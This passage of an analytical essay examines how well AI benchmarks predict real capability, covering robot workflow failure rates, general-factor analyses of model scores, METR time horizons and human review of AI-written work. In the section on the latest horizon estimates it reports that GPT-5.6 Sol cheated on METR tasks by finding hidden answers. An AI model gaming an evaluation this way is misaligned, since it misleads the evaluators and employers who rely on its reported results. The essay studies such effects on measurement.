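The comparison is informative because the jobs and models stayed the same and only the body changed. Fable 5.2 evidently had workable plans for five of the jobs but couldn't carry them out with arms attached. If the body made no difference, all five successes would come with the floating grippers only about 3% of the time. But 16 workflows is a small sample, and a score of zero doesn't indicate how close the models came to succeeding.

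The models did much better on separate tasks that started from a prepared scene. Fable 5.2 was again the best, completing 46 of 80. Kiến Thức doesn't report which of the two modes this figure comes from, so it can't be compared directly with the zero for whole jobs as if the same robot had produced both results.

It is tempting to conclude that models have a special weakness at long jobs, and Kiến Thức blames the difficulty of keeping track of the work over a long time. But the risk of a mistake builds up over a long job, as it does on the Tower of Hanoi, and this alone would produce a gap. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the job is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where pᵢ is the chance of completing step i. Fable 5.2's 46 out of 80 is 57.5%. Eighty tasks for 16 workflows would make five steps each, if the tasks are the parts of the workflows, and

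0.575⁵ ≈ 0.063

so a robot with that success rate on each step would finish about 6% of the jobs, or one in 16. It would finish none of the 16 about 35% of the time. To finish 90% of five-step jobs it would need to succeed at about 98% of the steps, and for jobs of twenty steps it would need about 99.5%.

The answer therefore depends on which mode produced the 46 successes. If they came from the robot with arms, its zero completed workflows is about what we would expect if the steps were independent, and needs no further explanation. If they came from the floating grippers, which completed five workflows, the successes must have clustered in certain jobs, because independent steps would give a result that good only about once in 400 tries.

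Steps in a real job are almost never independent. Some of the reasons lead a robot to finish more jobs than independence would predict, and others lead it to finish fewer. One reason it may finish more is that jobs differ in difficulty. Suppose every job has five steps, and the robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time in half the jobs and 20% of the time in the other half. Its average is 57.5% per step, but it finishes 77% of the easy jobs and hardly any of the hard ones, or 39% overall. A tester who assumed independence and raised the average to the fifth power would predict 6%.

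If the robot notices each failure and gets one more try with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises from 57.5% to about 82%, and it finishes 37% of five-step jobs. This only works if the object is still usable and within reach, so the robot could try again after dropping a spoon but usually not after dropping an egg.

Whole jobs are also harder than the separate tasks because the way a robot completes one step can make the next more difficult. A robot may put the cup down successfully but with the handle facing the wall, and then be unable to pick it up again. A little spilled milk on the counter can make the next cup slide. The separate tasks in Robots' Last Exam don't test this, because each begins with everything in its proper place. A tester could measure the effect by running each task twice, once from the prepared scene and once from the state the robot left after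 the previous step.

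## Do scores on many tasks reflect one general capability?

Researchers can't test a robot on every kitchen job or a language model on every kind of problem. If one general capability lay behind success at all of these tasks, a higher score on any good test would suggest that performance on the others had improved too. Progress on well-specified tasks could then indicate progress on vague abilities like deliberative reasoning. There is evidence for such a capability in language models, but it is weaker than it first looks because much of it comes from comparing old models with new ones.

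### Good at one test, good at the others

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. He explained this with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. Psychologists still place a general factor at the top of the hierarchy of human abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory.

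Language models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Two benchmarks from the same category, such as two maths tests, typically correlated at 0.79, only slightly higher than the 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. If a maths benchmark measured mainly mathematics, we would expect a bigger difference.

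Other researchers have found much the same with other models and tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a February 2026 Oxford master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, covers 4,395 openly available models and 19 short reasoning tasks, from spotting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. None was negative, and the lowest, 0.11, was between judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and working out who is lying. Kearns also describes a study by Ilić and Gignac (2024), who found an average correlation of 0.73 among 591 models and fitted a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

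### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI took these correlations as a reason to summarize a model's results in one number. This is difficult because models rarely take the same tests. Old benchmarks are too easy for new models, and new ones are so hard that old models would all score zero. Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams, and psychologists developed item response theory to deal with it.

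Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted that theory to AI. Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, on the same scale. The model's expected score is a logistic function of the difference:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α is large if a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, and small if the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.

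In an invented example where every slope is 1, a model scores 88% on an old benchmark with a difficulty of 0, so the model's capability is about 2. The same model scores 50% on a newer benchmark, which must therefore have a difficulty of 2. A later model takes only the newer benchmark and scores 73%, which puts its capability at 3. Because the first model took both benchmarks, their difficulties are on the same scale, and the formula predicts that the later model would score 95% on the old benchmark, although nobody has run that test.

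A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the available scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The public index now combines 41 benchmarks and includes only models with at least four results. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

One number per model fits the scores fairly well. On average, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues also compared their estimates with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models, and on the rest it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Single benchmarks accounted for less, with a median of 62% across the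 18 that had enough data. Combining benchmarks seems to remove some of the noise in each.

### What the first dimension leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to examine what a single number leaves out. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first. The first component captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model gets a high value by doing well across the benchmarks.

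The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues saw a related pattern in their formula's errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

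Half the variation is a lot for one component to explain, but the figure is hard to interpret. Some of the other half is noise, so the general dimension may be more dominant than it looks. However, Epoch filled in missing scores using the scores of similar models, which may make the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for a dominant first component, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to improve each one separately, but they work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

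Which world we are in matters for vague capabilities. A model that gets better at mathematics should also get better at things nobody trained it for in the deep world, but in the contingent world an ability that no customer pays for could go years without improving while the index rises. Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked on coding agents and did not get exceptional mathematics as a by-product. Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 got better at robot tasks it wasn't trained for is unverified, but if true it would be evidence for the deep world.

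As a test, Epoch suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what developers have trained their models on, so they can't be sure that anything is unusual for a model.

### When everything rises together

Suppose the best language model of each of four successive years scores 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a maths test, and the best robot of each year scores 10, 30, 45 and 75 on a laundry-folding test. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.99, but this shows only that both rose over time. It would be the same if the language models and the robots came from different companies that shared no data, staff or methods. The maths score rises by exactly 20 points a year, so subtracting the yearly trend leaves no variation for the laundry score to correlate with.

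The same thing happens with real benchmarks, as Epoch warns. METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL, so benchmarks that cover such a long period will correlate highly with each other. A benchmark that covers only models released since December 2024 could correlate less with the rest. The comparison with time horizons in Ho and colleagues' paper also needs care for this reason, because they picked the test models at random and the fitted models therefore came from the same years. A fair check would test whether the index predicts a model's time horizon better than the model's release date does.

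The simplest way to hold the date constant is to compare only models released within a few months of each other. If there are too few of those, a researcher can calculate a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two tests after removing what each shares with the date. If the tests correlate with each other at r₁₂ and with the release date at r₁ and r₂, it is

(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

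If each test correlates with release date at 0.8, Epoch's median correlation of 0.73 between tests gives a partial correlation, controlling for release date, of (0.73 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0.25, which is weak. If each test correlates with release date at only 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.58. The raw correlation of 0.73 is compatible with both results.

A fair comparison also needs models of similar size, trained with similar amounts of computation, and run with the same harness and reasoning budget, because a difference in any of these can raise many scores at once. Public leaderboards also complicate comparison because they contain many slightly modified versions of the same model. Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 entries to 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

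After Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's size could explain, the average correlation between his 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explains some of the agreement between tests, but probably not most of it. He did not remove the effect of release date or training methods, so 0.48 could still be too high.

Subtracting the effect of the date from scores can also remove most of the evidence for a general capability, if that capability is what has improved from year to year. The correlation among models of the same age is useful for choosing between current models, because it shows whether the better model on one test is likely to be the better one on another. Someone forecasting the next five years is interested in the trend itself, but would need to know why scores have been rising together before assuming they will continue to.

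### Predicting scores on new tasks

A more demanding test of a general capability is whether scores on some tasks predict scores on a task that the researcher has kept back. Kearns built what he calls the structured capabilities model for this. It has three layers. A language model's size influences a few underlying capabilities, the capabilities influence the scores, and each task also has an error of its own, for example because its instructions confuse some models:

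capability = w × log(size) + a part that size doesn't explain

adjusted score = a weighted sum of the capabilities + error

The scores are adjusted for lucky guesses and for the way they flatten out near 0% and 100%. Earlier methods were less complete. Psychologists' factor models leave out the size of the AI system, because people have no equivalent trait that predicts their test results, and computer scientists' versions don't account for the quirks of individual tests.

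Kearns hid each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. He then used the scores of the weakest 80% of models on the hidden task to learn how much each capability mattered for it, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. This imitates the problem of forecasting better models from worse ones, though the task isn't completely new, because the method uses most of the results on it.

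| Method | Average squared error for the strongest models |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Earlier method based on principal components | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The errors are on the adjusted scale, so they aren't percentage points. Both methods that used other tasks did far better on average than size alone, which suggests that performance on one task helps predict performance on another. The advantage of the structured model over the earlier method is much less certain. Kearns reports that it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.637). The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but if each method were equally likely to win each task, it would win at least 12 about 18% of the time. A single task, working out when someone was free to visit a place, accounts for 70% of the difference in average error.

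Kearns also concludes that the general factor in earlier studies was mostly a proxy for model size, which is a stronger claim than his results support. In a standard factor model of the raw scores, one dominant factor explained 72% of the shared variation. In the structured model, three sizeable factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on logic and common sense, and the third on tasks where the model has to keep track of a changing situation over several steps. But when Kearns kept the adjusted scores and left size out, he got almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). The dominant factor therefore seems to have disappeared because he adjusted the scores, not because he took account of size. His method also lets the factors correlate, so something general could still underlie all three.

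ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with demand levels", starts from the questions instead. The ADeLe Team, whose main paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, chose 18 demands that a question can make on whoever answers it. They include reasoning, attention, comprehension, knowledge of particular sciences, and the time the task would take a person. The team rates every question on these demands, using written rubrics that describe each level. It then builds a model's profile by plotting how often the model succeeds at each level of each demand. The team predicts whether the model will get a new question right by comparing the question's ratings with this profile.

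A question might need only simple logic but also advanced chemistry. A model that reasons well but knows little chemistry would probably fail it. A single index would have to treat this as a failure of general capability, while a profile of separate abilities would show that the model lacked chemistry knowledge.

The team tested the method on 15 language models. Given a random question that a model got right and another that it got wrong, the method predicted a higher chance of success on the first about 80% of the time, even for types of task left out of the predictor's training. Guessing would give 50%. The figure ranged from 73% for a small Llama model to 85% for GPT-4o. The average was only slightly higher, about 82%, for types of task the predictor had seen, so the method transfers quite well to new ones. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and the team acknowledges that much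 more powerful models have appeared since.

The team also used these ratings to compare the demands that 14 benchmarks are said to test with the demands their questions actually make. For the maths benchmark MATH, six demands appeared on at least one of the two lists, and one appeared on both. For nine of the benchmarks, including one called "Reasoning", the lists did not overlap. These results depend on the team's own rubrics and its rule for deciding when a benchmark measures something, but they suggest another reason for the high correlations, which is that tests with different names may be testing some of the same things.

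The ADeLe team thinks its approach predicts performance better than any single dimension does. This is plausible, but the accuracy figures given here can't establish it, because Epoch's formula predicts average scores on whole benchmarks and ADeLe predicts results on individual questions. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same hidden questions. ADeLe's profile of 18 abilities also doesn't rule out a general factor, since all 18 could rise and fall together.

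### First steps and jagged abilities

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, would not have been reassured by these correlations. He argued against what he called the "first-step fallacy", the belief that any improvement in a program is a step towards human-level intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. An index of altitude would show steady gains as the monkey moved to taller trees, even though climbing trees doesn't lead to building rockets.

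Melanie Mitchell, who worked on the ConceptARC study, restated the argument in 2021. She listed four common fallacies about AI, the first being that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, and noted that common sense had repeatedly been the obstacle.

Mitchell's later essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, adds that current systems have very uneven abilities. When people are good at one thing, we can often guess that they will be good at similar things. Mitchell argues that this isn't true of AI systems, which may solve advanced maths problems and then fail at elementary ones. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

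One of her examples shows that a good score can fail to carry over even to nearly the same task. A neural network described in 2018 was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. But it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers often appeared in the training photographs of malignant lesions. Its accuracy depended partly on this correlation, which would disappear in a clinic that didn't use rulers.

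Some of Mitchell's other evidence is out of date. For example, the irrelevant remark about small kiwis no longer misleads the strongest models. Performance is still uneven across tasks, though. GPT-6 Astra led on RoboDojo's robot tasks and arranged number tiles well, but it struggled to put tubes in a rack.

Jagged abilities can still rise together. Suppose three successive models score 70, 80 and 90 on maths and 10, 20 and 30 on reading clocks. Each model is far better at maths than at clocks, yet the two scores correlate perfectly. Mitchell compares abilities within one model, while the correlations compare the same abilities across models, so both she and Epoch can be right. The correlation is the relevant evidence for whether progress on maths comes with progress on clocks, once we have accounted for the shared trend.

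This reply works only for abilities that models have to some degree. The ADeLe team points out that factor analysis can't find an ability that every model in a study lacks, or that every model has, because the scores on it don't vary. For example, all nine models in Artificial Analysis's humanoid test failed the laundry task, so their scores on it can't correlate with anything and are evidence neither for nor against a general factor. Dreyfus and Mitchell were worried mainly about abilities that machines lacked altogether, and correlations between scores provide no evidence about those.

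The ADeLe team gives this as one reason why studies disagree about the number of factors. The other is that the studies used different and rather limited sets of benchmarks. A 2023 study found three factors, another found one, and Epoch found one large component and one small one. Psychologists could spend decades refining their tests because the structure of human abilities stays much the same, but the population of AI models changes every few months.

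### Rankings and distances

Even if we accept the index, we can't use its scores to work out what percentage more capable one model is than another, because the zero point is arbitrary. GPT-5's 150 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but in Ho and colleagues' original units, GPT-5's 2.65 is 35% higher than the 1.97 of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI warns that absolute values mean nothing by themselves, but it describes the scale as linear, so that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150.

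The claim about equal steps is harder to defend than the ranking, because the size of a step depends on the curve that Epoch chose. Under the logistic formula with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% is one unit, and so is a rise from 73% to 88%. If Epoch had assumed a straight line over this range, the first rise would count for about one and a half times as much as the second, though the models would stay in the same order. Scores tend to level off near 0% and 100%, so a curve is a better choice than a straight line, but many different curves level off. Such choices can matter a great deal, since adjusting the scores was enough to break up the dominant factor in Kearns's results.

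Whether AI progress appears to be speeding up depends partly on the scale used to measure it. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to a time horizon 16 times as long, so a steady climb on the index is exponential growth in the time horizon. Nobody has shown that either scale is the right one for reasoning in general.

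Comparisons between fields have a similar limit. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on maths benchmarks as we would expect from a model with 160 overall. These scores can show that one company's models are relatively good at mathematics or programming. They can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than programming over the long run, because Epoch scales every field to rise at the same pace as the general index.

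Rankings are safer to rely on, especially between models that are far apart. They can still shift when Epoch adds new benchmarks, because it estimates all the values together. A developer can also raise its model's rank by training for the benchmarks that count toward the score. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of openly available models do this more than other developers.

### Why robots have no comparable index

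No index like Epoch's is in general use for robots, partly because the formula needs many models that have taken several of the same tests. π0.5 is one of the few specialized robot models that testers have run on several benchmarks. It did far better on RoboLab than on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, so RoboDojo is harder for it. But one shared model can't put the two benchmarks on a common scale, because each has an unknown difficulty and an unknown slope. That would take at least two shared models, and a reliable scale would take many more, because robot scores from a few dozen trials depend so much on luck. The leading American companies mostly don't submit their models.

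The formula also gives each model a single capability value, regardless of the software or hardware it runs with. The software around a language model affects its scores, but the problem is worse for robots, where the result depends on the arm, the cameras and the controls, as GPT-6.2 Astra's trials with two sets of controls showed. An index would have to rate the whole system, so a robot with a new gripper would count as a new system with no past results.

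RoboArena compares models on robot tasks two at a time and rates them by which did better. Epoch leaves out ratings of this kind because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

More data would not necessarily reveal a general factor for robots. RoboDojo's simulated and real-world rankings agree only weakly if we leave out the two models that could do almost nothing. Both tests come from the same organizers and use similar kinds of task, so they ought to agree better than most pairs of tests.

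Anthropic's researchers have combined language models' results on several robot bodies into one score, probably the closest thing to an index so far, but it covers only general language models in one company's set-up. A useful next step would be to run ten or more language models released within a few months of each other on the same robots with the same controls, and check whether their order on Epoch's index predicts their order on the robots. Because the models would be about the same age, a high correlation couldn't come merely from both kinds of score having risen over the years.

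## Do benchmark gains predict success at open-ended work?

A program can check whether code passes a test, but not whether a research idea is worth a year of someone's time. People have to judge that kind of work, often without having said precisely what they wanted. Most of the benchmarks behind capability indices like Epoch's are scored automatically, so anyone who forecasts from them assumes that models that improve on these benchmarks also improve at work that people judge. Forecasters rely most on METR's time horizon.

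### How METR calculates a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR started by timing people. They used 170 tasks, nearly all in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a few seconds. It takes about an hour to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

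Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, so a model that fails half of these tasks isn't necessarily doing worse than the professionals.

Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of task length. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the model's 50% horizon, the chance of success is

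p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β is larger if success falls off more steeply with length. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) rounds to 4 hours 50, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the curve. At 27 minutes, (27/289)^β has to equal 1/4, which makes β about 0.585, and the other values follow:

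| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Opus 4.5's curve of success rate against task length is quite flat, so its 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the ratio was between a quarter and a sixth. The 80% horizon is more useful to an employer who needs a task done reliably, though even 80% would be poor for many jobs. Extending the curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 7 seconds, but this is not a credible estimate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring the 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

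The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. Nor does it mean that the model has an even chance of succeeding at every task of that length. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must separate the tasks it always solved from those it never did.

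### How certain are the latest values?

Horizons are now too long for METR to measure well. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, with 31 long tasks instead of 14. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already considered it nearly saturated. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

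The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the testers scored its cheating, and each estimate is also very uncertain. Even when cheating counts as failure, METR (2026) gives a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval was then 13 to 11,400 hours, or less than two days of work to more than five years.

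Sol's cheating matters for prediction as well as measurement, because an employer with the same task would usually have no hidden answer for the model to find, or would be unhappy if the model found one.

METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were consistently fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, all the horizons would shift in the same direction by a factor of 2.3, leaving the slope unchanged. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the slope, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the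 data to test for this.

### Is length the same as difficulty?

Critics of time horizons object that tasks can be difficult in many ways, and that the time a person needs can't measure them all. Proofreading a telephone directory might take a week, while noticing that a colleague is about to resign might take a second. Picking up a can of Coke also takes a person about a second, but it is still hard for robots.

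METR counts only coherent pieces of work that can't easily be split up, so it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. This rule doesn't help with tasks that are short because people are very good at them.

Defenders of using human completion time to measure difficulty reply that it doesn't need a theory of difficulty so long as it predicts whether models succeed. It does this fairly well on Kwa and colleagues' tasks, where the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in how often models succeed. Because those are software tasks with clear goals, the result is good evidence about similar tasks, but applying it to management or housework requires assuming that the same relationship holds there.

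Even within software, tasks that take people longer aren't always much harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the usual assumption holds fairly well, so the result casts more doubt on the older part of METR's trend than on recent gains.

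A model's time horizon also depends heavily on whose working times are used to measure it. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to resolve some issues from METR's own software projects. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times but were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire two hours. A model with an eight-hour horizon might do only what an experienced employee does in 30 to 90 minutes.

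Kwa and colleagues also tested whether models do worse on messy work. They checked the longer tasks for 16 features of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. For a given length, models did worse on the messier tasks, but their scores on the messier and less messy halves rose at similar rates, which is mildly reassuring for forecasters. However, the average task had about three of the 16 features and none had more than eight, while the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. The result therefore covers only tasks less messy than that.

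METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looks further beyond software. Horizons for competition maths and science questions were comparable to those for programming and grew at similar rates. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were also growing quickly. Tesla's self-driving software, the closest example to robotics in the comparison, improved more slowly, doubling about every 20 months, compared with about every 7 months for the software tasks studied by Kwa and colleagues. These 2025 figures come from rougher data, but they suggest that exponential growth in one field can coexist with much slower exponential growth in another. A forecast for driving based on METR's main chart would have correctly predicted improvement but greatly overestimated its pace.

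### When people grade the work

A more direct test is to show work that a program has scored to the people who would have to use it. In 2025 METR did this with 18 tasks from open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to add to the project. Typical faults were missing tests, poor documentation and code that was hard to maintain. In a larger study in March 2026, maintainers reviewed AI-written patches that had passed the tests of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and would have rejected roughly half. METR adjusted that figure to account for maintainers also rejecting some human-written patches that the projects had accepted.

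So automatic scores overstate how much usable work models produce, but they could still predict improvement. If maintainers reject half the passing patches every year and the score rises from 40% to 80%, the share of usable patches rises from 20% to 40%, so both double. The score misleads about progress only if the rejected share changes, for instance because developers train models to pass tests and neglect what the tests don't cover.

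Developers have a reason to do that, because training by trial and error works best when a program can check whether the model succeeded. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three of the measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that harder-to-check tasks might not have seen the same speed-up. The tasks that are easiest to use in a benchmark are therefore also the easiest to train on, which would make benchmarks a biased sample of what people want done.

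METR has begun to test models on tasks that are less convenient to evaluate. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested it on five difficult tasks. One required the model to train a small language model within a budget, and another used a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also covers tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but remained weaker on judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

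A score of zero useful evaluations is hard to interpret because METR's staff are professional evaluation designers, and few professional programmers would meet their standard either. The philosophical task is fairer in that respect because METR compared the models with people.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a more realistic trial. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' original authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the authors may have been harder to satisfy because they had already answered the questions in their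 own way. Still, these results are what we would expect if agents' engineering skill is ahead of their research judgment.

Human grading doesn't always put models at a disadvantage. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the human contestants' solutions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends extending this to other fields where people already judge one another's work, for example by entering model-written stories in contests or submitting model-written papers to law reviews. If the judges don't know which entries came from a model, this would test open-ended ability much better than a benchmark does, but it would be slow and expensive.

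### What happens inside companies

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published how often its agents complete its researchers' real tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length. The lower half of the table comes from fitting the type of curve METR uses to those two rates, with each range placed at its geometric midpoint.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
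|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| *Length at which the curve reaches 50%* | *about 50 minutes* | *about 2.2 hours* |
| *Length at which the curve reaches 80%* | *about 13 minutes* | *about 16 minutes* |

A curve through two points gives only a crude estimate, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. But if they are roughly right, they explain how people can look at the same company and disagree about how fast AI is improving. The 50% length doubled about every five months, close to the four months usually quoted for METR's recent trend, while the 80% length hardly changed.

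The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, focuses on the 80% horizon. After adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he also gets about 16 minutes, and he gets about 9 minutes from similar data at Google. By his estimate, current models' scores on Epoch's index imply 80% horizons on METR's tasks of roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

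Some of that gap probably comes from differences in whose working time is counted. METR timed people new to the code, while OpenAI's and Google's estimates may refer to staff who know it well. If they do, METR's own factor of 5 to 18 for this difference would shrink the gap at OpenAI from 33 to about 2 to 7, and the one at Google from 41 to about 2 to 8. The benchmark figure in Naam's comparison is also a projection, because METR's suite is too small to measure such long horizons properly. Naam is right that the charts don't describe everyday work at these companies, but the evidence doesn't support a shortfall as large as "33 times".

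The researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved. The figures would understate the agents' improvement if staff now hand over harder work, and overstate it if staff have learned to avoid tasks the agents do badly. Benchmarks avoid this problem because their tasks stay the same, but those tasks are not work that anyone needed done.

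Success also varies by type of work, and how easy the result is to check doesn't fully explain the variation. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A program can test code, so the last figure would be high if automatic checking were all that mattered. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

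The agents' success rate still doesn't measure how much time they save. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work through 246 real issues in projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each issue to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. Models were already doing well on coding benchmarks at the time, so this is a clear case of good scores failing to predict a benefit.

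METR's first finding, that developers were 19% slower with AI, is out of date. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, the estimates it published in February 2026 suggested a speed-up, though the intervals still included no effect. Many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably removed the cases where it helps most. The first trial also found that developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and that finding has held up better. In a survey, OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months, but the developers in METR's first trial might have said something similar despite being slower with AI.

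### Why scores and results come apart

Weak tests are one possible reason, as with the patches that passed every check but that maintainers would still have rejected. The model may have been able to do better work, since the score didn't depend on documentation or tidy code. The remedy is to improve the scoring rule, or to tell the model what the reviewers want and have them review its work again. If most of the rejected patches then became acceptable, the problem was the test.

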